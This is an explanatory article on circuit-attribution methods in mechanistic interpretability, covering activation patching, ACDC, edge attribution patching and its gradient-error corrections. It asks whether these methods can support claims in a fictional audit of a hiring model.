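# Agreement between circuit-attribution methods and their use as audit evidence

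## What is a circuit attribution, and what would an auditor use it for?

A circuit attribution is a claim about which internal parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. Such claims come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. The behaviour is usually narrow, such as completing a certain type of sentence with the right name. The parts that the analyst selects make up a *circuit*, which is supposed to produce the behaviour with little contribution from the rest of the network. Researchers began producing circuits to understand models. Some now propose to file them as evidence about systems that make decisions about people. This use calls for a higher standard, because an auditor has to rely on the result without having done the analysis.

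### The transformer as a graph

The networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Two kinds of component work on these numbers. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks transform the numbers at a single position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every component reads its input from the stream and adds its output back. At the end, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

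Because the outputs add up, each component's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. Each component's output therefore enters the input of every later component. Each of these connections is called an edge, and the components and edges together form a graph. A circuit is a subset of that graph.

Researchers in this field usually study GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 edges, treating each head's three inputs separately (two determine where the head takes information from, and the third determines what it passes on). A circuit of a few hundred edges is about one per cent of the graph, and there are an enormous number of possible circuits of that size.

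### Clean inputs, corrupted inputs and activation patching

To find the parts behind a behaviour, the analyst needs an input that elicits it (the clean input) and a matched input that does not (the corrupted input). The best-known example is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). One clean input is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". For the corrupted input, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the sentence doesn't single out one answer.

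The task metric is the single number the analyst reads from the output to measure the behaviour. Here it is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 clean examples, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The model scored the right name higher in 99.3% of the examples.

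Activation patching then measures what each component contributes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the analyst runs the model on the clean input and saves each component's activation, meaning the numbers it outputs.
2. In the corrupted run, the analyst runs the model on the corrupted input and records the task metric.
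3. In the patched run, the analyst runs the corrupted input again but overwrites one component's activation with the value from the clean run. Everything after that component recomputes as usual, and the analyst records the metric once more.

The change in the metric between the second run and the third is the component's exact effect. Zhang and Nanda divide it by the whole gap between clean and corrupted behaviour:

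effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the behaviour. With a different corrupted input, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the right answer becomes "John". If the logit difference were 3.5 on the clean input, −3.5 on the corrupted input and 0 after patching a certain head (invented figures), that head would score 0.5.

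This procedure, which puts clean values into a corrupted run, is called denoising. The analyst can also put corrupted values into a clean run and see what breaks, which is called noising. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two methods can identify different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show with a toy case in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose that component C produces the right output only if A and B both supply the right input. Denoising misses both A and B, because restoring one achieves nothing while the other is still corrupted. Noising finds both, because corrupting either one breaks the output. Now suppose that either A or B is enough. Noising then misses both, because the other component still supplies the right input, while denoising finds both.

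The choice of corrupted input matters just as much, because patching can only find components that handle the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can locate the components that process which politician is named, but not the ones that determine that the answer should be a country, since those behave the same way in both runs.

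Ablation, a cruder technique related to patching, removes a part's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, so they used averages over the three-name sentences instead. These averages preserve the grammar of the sentence but remove the information about which name occurs twice. Ablating everything outside a circuit shows how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces on its own, which is called faithfulness.

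### What the IOI circuit contains

The circuit that Wang and colleagues published has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.) Duplicate token heads, including 0.1 and 3.0, are active at the second "John" and signal that the name has already occurred. Induction heads such as 5.5 and 6.9 produce the same signal using input from the previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S stands for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name mover heads away from "John". The three name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then copy "Mary" to the output. Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues could only guess why. Eight backup name movers take over the copying only when the regular name movers are disabled.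 The circuit has no MLP blocks because the study did not trace them. This is a limitation, since disabling every MLP block after the first layer left the model unable to do the task.

### A hiring audit

A fictional company sells a language model for ranking job applications. The model reads a job description and an application, and the company ranks applicants by a score, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" at the end of the text. An auditor has to decide whether to accept the company's claim that the model does not use the applicant's name.

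The obvious test is for the auditor to submit the same application under different names and see whether the score changes, which requires no access to the model's internals. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports an experiment that varied only the names on 1,073 synthetic résumés for 232 job titles, producing nearly a million model-written summaries. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with a nameless control and found that some models scored the named ones higher and others scored them lower. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which also swaps names on identical résumés, notes that New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

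If the score changes, the company's statement is false, and the auditor doesn't need a circuit to show it. The auditor learns less from an unchanged score, which reveals little beyond the names and applications tested. Evidence from inside the model looks attractive here because, if no path carries information from the name to the score, untested names should not affect the score either. Regulators also ask how systems work. Mahale points to Annex IV of the EU AI Act, which requires the documentation of a high-risk system to describe its "general logic", and calls circuit discovery the most developed interpretability tool for providing that description.

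Suppose the company files a circuit. To find it, the company's analyst made pairs of applications, each consisting of a qualified applicant's application and a copy with an irrelevant work history, and patched activations between them. The circuit takes information from the work history and the list of qualifications, but not from the name.

Both applications in each of the filing's pairs carried the same name, so patching between them could not have found a component that handles names, whether or not the model has one. A competent auditor would send the filing back and ask for pairs that differ in the name. Even a perfect answer about names would not rule out bias, because a model can disadvantage a group without reading anyone's name. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites work by Raghavan and colleagues, who found that adverse impact can arise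 even when a vendor leaves protected attributes out of the inputs, and that vendors often fail to substantiate their claims about reducing bias.

### Presence, role and absence

The company's filing mixes three kinds of claim that need different evidence. A presence claim is that the components in the circuit contribute to the behaviour, so patching them changes the ranking. A role claim is that a component does a specific job, for example that one head matches listed skills against the job description. An absence claim is that nothing outside the circuit contributes to the behaviour, so an auditor can ignore the rest of the model.

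A claim of presence is the easiest to support. The analyst patches the named components and reports the effects, and the claim still holds if someone later finds more components.

Identifying the role of each part takes further work, which the literature treats as a separate step. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates the search for the subgraph and leaves the function of each part as a hypothesis for the researcher to test afterwards. Wang and colleagues tested whether name movers copy names in general by measuring how often a head's output would place the name it read among the model's top five predictions. The rate was above 95% for all three name movers, against less than 20% for an average head. But their findings on induction heads show the risk of borrowing labels from other work. Earlier research had described these heads as continuing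 repeated patterns, whereas in the IOI circuit their output is used to mark a position.

A claim of absence needs the most evidence, because it covers every component the analyst did not select and a single counterexample disproves it. Ablating each of those components in turn and finding no effect is not enough, because one component can compensate for the loss of another. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three regular name movers at once, the backup name movers took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Similarly, if two heads in the hiring model both carry the name to the score and either suffices, ablating each one separately may show almost no effect, and the analyst would wrongly clear both.

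The remedy is to test components in combination. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for completeness by removing the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the two. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two should stay close whichever set is removed. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the test could cover only a sample. Removing random subsets and whole classes of heads produced small discrepancies, but a search for bad cases found sets for which the circuit and model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The best-known circuit in the field therefore failed its own hardest test for missing parts. These results also cover only one family of sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold for the inputs the analyst used, whereas the company's statement covers every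 application the model will ever process.

"The model does not use the applicant's name" is an absence claim, but circuit methods mostly produce presence claims. The step from presence to absence is easy to miss in a well-written report. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls such reports "minimal circuit stories" and cautions that they can mislead when key validity checks are missing.

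### Two analysts, one model

Even before anyone argues about what a circuit proves, analysts face a more basic difficulty because they have many accepted methods to choose from. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) collects thirteen discovery algorithms in one software library. Each algorithm has its own settings, and some estimate the effects of patching from gradients instead of measuring them.

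Even plain activation patching can yield different lists of heads, depending on how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda ran it on GPT-2 small and the IOI task with two published corruption methods. One swaps the second "John" for "Mary", and the other adds random noise to the model's numerical representation of that token. With the probability of the right name as the metric, the swap detected one of the three name movers and neither of the two main duplicate token heads. The noise detected no name movers and one duplicate token head. Every head that either method detected belongs to the published circuit, so both lists are right about the heads they include. But they contradict each other if each is read as a complete list, and both omit most of the name movers.

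In the hiring audit, two analysts might test the model with pairs of inputs that differ only in the name. One swaps in another name and the other adds noise, and both follow published practice. The first reports an attention head that carries information about the name towards the score, the second reports none, and the company files the second report. Competent analysts using accepted methods can name different components in the same model, and an auditor who has only one of their reports cannot tell from it what the other would have contained.

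## How do the methods score and select components?

The two analysts in the hiring audit used the same method and differed only in how they corrupted the name. Most published circuits involve more choices. The analyst scores each part of the model on many pairs of prompts, combines the scores, and decides which parts to keep. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat these as separate stages and write the circuit as a function of the combined scores and the analyst's settings. Two analysts can therefore agree on every score and still report different circuits because they chose different settings.

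### Patching every edge

Patching a component changes what every later component receives from it. Patching an edge changes what a single recipient receives. The analyst runs the model on the clean input, but in the input of one later component replaces the sender's clean output with its corrupted output. The exact effect of the edge is then

effect = M(clean run with the edge corrupted) − M(clean run)

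where M is the task metric. This is noising, applied to one connection at a time.

The number of connections makes scoring them difficult. In GPT-2 small, each head has three inputs, called the query, key and value, and each input reads from the token embeddings and from every component in earlier layers. That makes 31,320 edges into heads. The MLP blocks, which also read from the heads in their own layer, receive another 1,014, and the final output receives 157, for the total of 32,491 that Mahale gives. With one input per head instead of three, the total would be 11,611. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* gives 32,923 edges for the same model, exactly three more per head, so the number of edges in "one per cent of the edges" depends slightly on which count is used.

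According to Méloux and colleagues, exact scoring takes two forward passes (runs of the model from input to output) for every edge and every prompt pair. For 1,000 pairs, that is about 65 million runs, which would take seven and a half days at a hundred runs per second. An analyst can halve the number of runs by saving the clean result, but larger models have more edges and each run is slower.

### Path patching

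Wang and colleagues used a related technique, path patching, to trace the IOI circuit. It measures how much one head (the sender) influences the behaviour through a chosen later component (the receiver). The first two of its four runs save the activations on the clean and corrupted inputs. In the third, the analyst runs the clean input, replaces the sender's output with its corrupted value, holds all the other heads at their clean values, and saves the value the receiver would then compute. In the fourth, the analyst runs the clean input again with the receiver set to that saved value and measures the logit difference.

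Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route from sender to receiver that passes through a third head. The MLP blocks recompute, so a route through an MLP still counts. In a graph that treats MLP blocks as components, the edge between the same two heads excludes that route. Two reports can therefore give different numbers for "the connection from head 5.5 to head 8.6" even if neither contains a mistake.

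Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned path patching into a general test. The analyst lists the paths from input to output that they think matter. The test unfolds the network so that every path has its own copy of the input, then feeds the clean input to the listed paths and a different input to all the others. If the list is right, the output should barely change. The researchers tested the standard account of induction heads in a small two-layer model. It explained 28.2% of the effect, and a revised list of paths explained 48.6%, where 0% means no better than assuming the induction heads do nothing.

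This method tests a hypothesis that the analyst must supply. Scoring every path is infeasible because GPT-2 small has about 10^17 of them, even when each head is treated as having one input.

### ACDC

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced, searches for the circuit by cutting edges as it goes:

1. The analyst chooses a threshold, τ, and starts with the whole graph.
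2. The algorithm visits the components in order, from the output back to the input.
3. At each component, it tries corrupting each incoming edge in turn, while every edge it has already cut stays corrupted.
4. If the output moves further from the full model's output by less than τ, it cuts the edge for good. Otherwise it puts the edge back.

By default, the distance in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. The rule for cutting an edge is

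D(full model, circuit without the edge) − D(full model, current circuit) < τ

Exact patching tests each edge with the rest of the model intact. ACDC tests each edge in what remains after earlier cuts, so whether it keeps an edge can depend on when it tests that edge. ACDC's developers worked from later layers to earlier ones and reported one case in which the order affected the results. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) also lists the order as an important setting and notes that ACDC discards a component once no path connects it to the output.

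The threshold, τ, matters more. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that raising τ gives a smaller circuit but allows a larger departure from the full model. On the IOI task, a run with τ = 0.0575 and one input per head kept nine heads, all of them in Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26. A run with τ = 0.00398 on the larger graph kept 443 edges. The resulting circuit included the negative name movers, which the first run had missed, but also heads such as 9.2 and 11.11, which are not in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

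ACDC's first run took eight minutes on one data-centre GPU, while runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. The published loop tries each edge at most once, so the number of trials grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) say in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the number of passes grows exponentially with the number of components, which looks too pessimistic. ACDC still needs many runs, and it has to make its cuts in sequence because each cut changes the next test.

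### Attribution patching and EAP

Attribution patching avoids running the model once per edge. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the metric changes as each number inside the model changes. If the metric responded to an activation in a straight line, then the gradient times the size of the change would equal the exact effect. Attribution patching assumes the straight line:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of M at the clean input

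Activations are lists of numbers, so the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If a component's output changes by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.3), the estimate is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7.

Syed and colleagues applied this to edges and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

score(u → v) = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · gradient at v's input

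The method takes little compute because v's input is a plain sum. Adding a small amount to that input has the same effect whichever component supplied it, so all the edges that enter v share one gradient. GPT-2 small has 157 sources of output and 445 places where a component or the final output reads its input. One forward pass on each prompt gives the outputs, and one backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients) gives all the gradients. Each of the 32,491 scores is then a product of two lists that the analyst already has.

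EAP cannot use ACDC's default metric, the KL divergence from the unpatched model's output. On the clean input with nothing patched, this divergence is zero, which is its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific metrics such as the logit difference.

### When the straight line fails

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that a single activation a determines the metric:

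M(a) = 1 − e^(−a)

The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens out. Let a be 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The metric falls from 0.950 to 0 when the analyst patches the activation, so the exact effect has size 0.950. The gradient at any point is e^(−a), and the change in activation has size 3. The estimate depends on where the analyst takes the gradient:

| Where the gradient comes from | Calculation | Estimated size |
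|---|---|---|
| Clean point, as in EAP | 3 × 0.050 | 0.149 |
| Corrupted point | 3 × 1 | 3.0 |
| Average of the two endpoints | 3 × 0.525 | 1.57 |
| Average of three midpoints (a = 0.5, 1.5, 2.5) | 3 × 0.304 | 0.912 |
| Exact effect | 0.950 − 0 | 0.950 |

The clean estimate is less than a sixth of the true value because the metric has saturated near a = 3, where a small change in the activation barely affects it, although removing the whole activation would change it a great deal. Such underestimates can also change the ranking. Suppose that another component contributes 0.2 to the metric linearly. EAP scores it correctly at 0.2 and ranks it above the saturated component, whose true effect is almost five times as large. An analyst who kept only the higher-scoring of the two would discard the component with the larger effect.

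### EAP-IG

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, proposed taking gradients at several points between the two inputs and averaging them. They borrowed the idea from integrated gradients, an older technique for scoring input words, and called their method EAP-IG. It keeps EAP's difference in outputs and changes only the gradient:

score(u → v) = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · average over k = 1, …, m of the gradient at v's input on blend k

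Blend k is the corrupted input moved a fraction k/m of the way towards the clean one. Because words cannot be blended, the method blends the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens when they enter the model. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5, which in theory makes EAP-IG five times as slow as EAP. EAP-IG can use KL divergence as its metric because most of the blends differ from the clean input, so the gradient is no longer zero.

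The published formula samples the end of each interval, including the clean point, whereas the example used midpoints. With five steps, it gives 0.693 for the saturated component, which is much closer to the true value than 0.149 but not as close as the estimate from three midpoints. A hundred steps would give 0.936.

These figures assume that the activation moves in a straight line from 0 to 3. EAP-IG does not guarantee this, because it blends the inputs, and the layers in between can bend the path. Suppose the activation is the square of the input, and the input goes from 0 to about 1.73. Halfway along, the activation is 0.75 instead of 1.5. More of the samples now fall on the steep part of the curve, and the estimate settles at about 1.51 however many steps the analyst takes. Blending inputs gives a straight path only in a case as simple as the original example, and in a real transformer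 all the other components change along the way as well.

A second version of EAP-IG interpolates the activations directly, which does follow the path in the example. Hanna and colleagues describe a similar method as slower, because its running time grows with the model's depth, and report that it performs about as well as theirs. Méloux and colleagues also test a shortcut called clean-corrupted, which averages the gradients at the two endpoints only (the row with 1.57 in the example). Later fixes, such as AtP*, RelP and GIM, change the gradient calculation in other ways.

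In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compute gradients on several paraphrases of each prompt and rank components by their share in the directions the gradients have in common. This method needs no corrupted prompts. That saves the work of designing prompt pairs, but a hiring audit about names depends on the contrast between the prompts in each pair.

### Learned masks

Another family of methods trains the selection. The analyst attaches an adjustable weight, called a mask, to each part of the model. At 1 the part passes on its clean activation, at 0 its corrupted one, and in between a mixture of the two. The model's own weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the masks to minimise

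distance from the full model's output + λ × number of parts kept

The number λ sets the penalty for keeping a part. At the end, the analyst rounds every mask to 0 or 1, and the parts whose masks round to 1 form the circuit.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* adapted an earlier method, Subnetwork Probing, in this way and tried values of λ from 0.01 to 250. That version masks components, and its edge count includes every edge between surviving components. Edge Pruning, a 2024 method, masks edges instead, so it can keep two components while removing the edge between them.

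Masks have an advantage over separate scores because the optimiser evaluates components together. If two heads can substitute for each other, it can detect that the circuit needs at least one of them. But once the circuit includes one, the sparsity penalty favours dropping the other, even if the full model uses both. A component's absence from the circuit is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use it.

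### From scores to a circuit

ACDC and learned masks produce a circuit. Exact patching, EAP and EAP-IG score every edge on every prompt pair, and the analyst still has to turn these scores into a circuit.

The analyst must first decide how to combine an edge's effects across prompts. Suppose that patching an edge in the hiring model raises the score by 1 in half of the pairs and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average effect is zero, so the edge disappears from the results. If the analyst averages the absolute values instead, the same edge scores 1. Bias audits are meant to find this kind of edge, which favours some names and penalises others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn of the same cancellation in their own measures, but they also describe using it to remove influences that the analyst doesn't want to study. If the analyst takes the median, an edge that matters for only a tenth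 of the prompts can score zero.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, take the top K% of components for each prompt and keep those that appear in at least P% of the prompts, rather than averaging the scores. They often use K = 10 and P = 50. At P = 100, a component has to be in the top K% for every prompt, and almost no individual neurons inside the MLP blocks met this requirement. A head that handles one uncommon group of names would fail even at P = 50 if few of the test applications contained those names.

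The analyst then decides whether negative scores count. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by absolute score, which keeps parts that work against the behaviour. They note that keeping only helpful edges would give a circuit that performs better but omits parts the model uses, such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. ACDC has the same problem when it optimises the logit difference, and on IOI it found no negative name movers at any threshold. Sign conventions also differ. Syed and colleagues record the change in the metric when they corrupt an edge, so helpful edges have negative scores. Hanna and colleagues turn the metric into a loss, for which lower is better, so helpful edges have positive scores.

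After scoring the edges, researchers apply a cut-off to decide which ones to keep. A threshold keeps every edge above a certain score, while a top-k rule keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring edges. Researchers still have to choose the threshold or the value of k. Hanna and colleagues tried sizes from 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 where necessary, looking for circuits that contained 1–2% of the edges and recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. They chose the edges by a greedy search, which builds the circuit step by step, because it gave more faithful circuits than simply taking the highest-scoring edges.

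Finally, the chosen edges have to connect. A head that receives nothing from the rest of the circuit has only corrupted inputs, and a head whose output goes nowhere contributes nothing. Hanna and colleagues remove such heads and repeat the process until every remaining part lies on a route from input to output. On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP's selections of 100 and 200 edges contained no complete route, so this clean-up deleted them entirely. Of 1,000 selected edges, 807 remained for EAP and 916 for EAP-IG. A filing that reports only the number of edges selected therefore omits the circuit's final size.

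### The methods compared

Every method in the table requires a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt, and a measure of the change in output. The last column lists the other choices each method requires. Compute is given per prompt pair unless otherwise noted.

| Method | What it estimates | Cost | Further choices for the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | Effect of corrupting one edge with the rest of the model intact (measured directly) | Up to two forward passes per edge | How to combine prompts; treatment of signs; cut-off; clean-up |
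| Path patching | Effect of one sender through chosen receivers, or of a chosen set of paths (measured directly) | Four forward passes per sender and set of receivers in the IOI version; the first two are reusable | Which senders, receivers or paths to test; which components to hold fixed |
| ACDC | Effect of cutting an edge after all the earlier cuts (measured directly) | Up to one forward pass per edge, in sequence | Threshold τ; order of edges |
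| EAP | Exact effect of each edge, from the gradient at the clean input | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all edges together | How to combine prompts; treatment of signs; cut-off; clean-up |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | The same effect, from gradients averaged over blended inputs | About m times EAP | Number of steps m, and all the choices for EAP |
| EAP-IG (activations) | The same effect, from gradients averaged over blended activations | More than the input version; grows with depth | Number of steps m, and all the choices for EAP |
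| Learned masks | A small set of parts that together reproduce the output | A training run with many forward and backward passes over the whole set of prompts | Penalty λ; training settings; whether to mask components or edges |

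## How far do gradient estimates depart from exact patching?

The saturation example shows that a gradient can miss most of a component's effect, but not how often this happens in a real model. To find out, researchers run exact patching on the same components and compare the two sets of scores. When building a circuit, errors in the ranking of components matter more than errors in the size of their scores, because the cut-off depends on the ranking.

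### An early comparison

When Syed and colleagues introduced EAP, they compared its estimates with exact patching on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they took as a sign that EAP makes edges look about twice as important as they are.

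It is doubtful that the slope of 0.531 means the gradient estimates are uniformly doubled. The slope of a fitted line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so two sets of scores with almost the same spread would produce a slope of 0.531. The figures fit noisy estimates, too large for some edges and too small for others, at least as well as they fit uniformly doubled ones.

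Some of the largest estimates were too large. For the most extreme edge, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the estimate based on the gradient at the clean point was too large. In the saturation example, the curve was flat at the clean end, so the estimate was too small. Even so, EAP recovered the published circuits better than ACDC on two of the three tasks they tried, which suggests that rough scores can still separate most of a circuit from the rest of the model.

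### Components that the estimate misses

A score that is too high does little harm if the analyst patches the top-scoring components afterwards, because the analyst will then see the mistake. A tiny score for a component with a large effect is worse, because the analyst has no reason to patch that component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) looked for these false negatives in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and found two common causes.

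Saturated attention is one case in which gradient estimates depart far from exact patching. An attention head uses softmax to turn a score for each earlier token into shares of attention that add up to 1. Suppose there are only two tokens and the first scores 6 higher, which gives it a share of 0.9975. If patching the query reverses the gap to −6, that share falls to 0.0025, a drop of 0.995. But at the clean point, the share changes by only 0.0025 per unit of the gap, so for the 12-unit change the gradient predicts a drop of 0.03, which is 97% less than the actual drop.

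The fix is to recompute the softmax with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for the steps after the softmax. In the example, this gives the drop of 0.995 exactly. Doing it for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. An estimate that gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, gives a total of 0.01, which is 90% too low.

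Kramár and colleagues address this with a procedure called GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recalculates the estimate, and averages the absolute values. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through only one of them. Blocking that layer gives 1.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.01. GradDrop divides the sum by 11, one less than the number of layers, which gives 0.1. This matches the true effect only because of the numbers in this example, but the component no longer disappears from the ranking.

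AtP* is the corrected method with both changes. The evidence is clearer for the softmax fix than for GradDrop. Many of the missed queries and keys had large changes in attention, as expected if saturation caused the misses. For cancellation, Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons that GradDrop recovered. The direct effect was 5 times the total in one and 12 times in another, which fits the explanation, but the third had no direct effect. GradDrop also needs one backward pass per layer, and it helps less when the analyst averages over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

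### Curvature and the remainder

AtP* repairs two particular failures. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, treat the error more generally. They split the exact effect into three terms:

exact effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the change in the activation, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the activation. The first term is the ordinary gradient estimate. The second is the error due to curvature at the clean point, and the remainder is the error due to changes in curvature away from that point.

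In the saturation example, the activation is a single number, so H is the second derivative of the metric. At a = 3 it is −0.050, and δ is −3. The curvature term is ½ × 9 × 0.050 = 0.224 in size and has the same sign as the estimate. Adding it raises the estimate from 0.149 to 0.373, against a true value of 0.950, so more than half of the effect is still in the remainder.

Splitting the change into smaller steps reduces the remainder, because the method measures the gradient and curvature again at each step. Five steps give 0.902. EAP-IG gave 0.693 using the same five points, so the curvature terms account for the whole improvement. The three midpoint gradients gave 0.912 with less than a third of the backward passes, which shows that where the gradients are taken can matter as much as whether curvature is added.

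A program can calculate the curvature term without writing out H, which would be enormous for a real activation. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ, and differentiates again to get what is called a Hessian–vector product.

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term as a warning. Their reliability score is its size divided by the size of the estimate:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |gradient · δ|

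A low score is good, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. The saturated component scores 0.224 / 0.149 = 1.5, well above the 0.3 threshold used in several tests. The true error is 5.4 times the estimate, so the score correctly marks the estimate as unreliable but greatly understates the error.

In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But this flagged 40% of all components, and nearly two in three flags were false alarms. The score worked much better on components whose activations changed more. When components were divided into quarters by the size of this change, a badly estimated component scored higher than a well-estimated one in the same quarter more than 97% of the time, in every quarter except the one with the smallest changes.

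Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, which comes from the component's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the gradient estimate with local curvature alone produced errors above 750%. The gradient can therefore badly misestimate a component's effect even when the component's local curvature is small.

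Zhang and Wang give two different accounts of how much compute the correction needs. They count two backward passes per head, or 2,048 per prompt for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, but elsewhere they describe getting the corrections for all heads from two backward passes in total. These procedures give different results because a single product over all heads adds each head's interactions with every other head to its own curvature, while patching one head on its own involves no such interactions. A report that uses the correction should specify which version the analyst ran.

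### The size of the errors

Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task, using models from five families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure, top-5 error, is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of the exact effects. The table shows six of the combinations. In the Greater-Than task, the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The estimates in the last column use the average of ten gradients, taken while changing only one head's activation, whereas EAP-IG changes the whole input.

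| Model and task | Plain estimate | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps | Ten averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
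| Pythia-410M, factual completion | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

Across all 14, the plain estimate's error ranged from 7% to 69%. The lowest figure, for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, is questionable because the task requires each two-digit number to be a single token and, according to a note in the paper, Gemma splits such numbers in two. The next lowest error is 15%.

One step of correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases, but more than doubled it for Pythia-410M on IOI. In that case, the activations changed so much between the two prompts that the curvature at the clean point was a poor guide to the rest of the path. The paper's text reports reductions of 72–90% for attention heads, but those are medians over all heads and prompts. For the five heads that matter most, the improvement was often much smaller, and on Llama-3.1-8B's factual completions it was only 5%.

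On the factual tasks, averaging gradients over ten steps reduced the error for Pythia-410M only from 69% to 64%. This is puzzling, because when only one activation changes, the estimate must converge to the exact effect given enough steps. Either the metric changes very abruptly somewhere along the path, or the estimate and the reference measure slightly different things. Until we know which, there is little reason to expect more steps to make the estimate accurate on this kind of task.

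Gradient estimates can misjudge the size of effects badly and still rank heads in roughly the right order. Zhang and Wang compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of heads and 0 if they agree on half. It ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on IOI to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on factual completion, which means the estimate put 68% to 86% of pairs in the same order as exact patching. Zhang and Wang call this strong, which seems generous at the lower end. The highest τ came from a task with a top-5 error of 52%, so neither measure can replace the other. The one-step correction barely changed τ anywhere.

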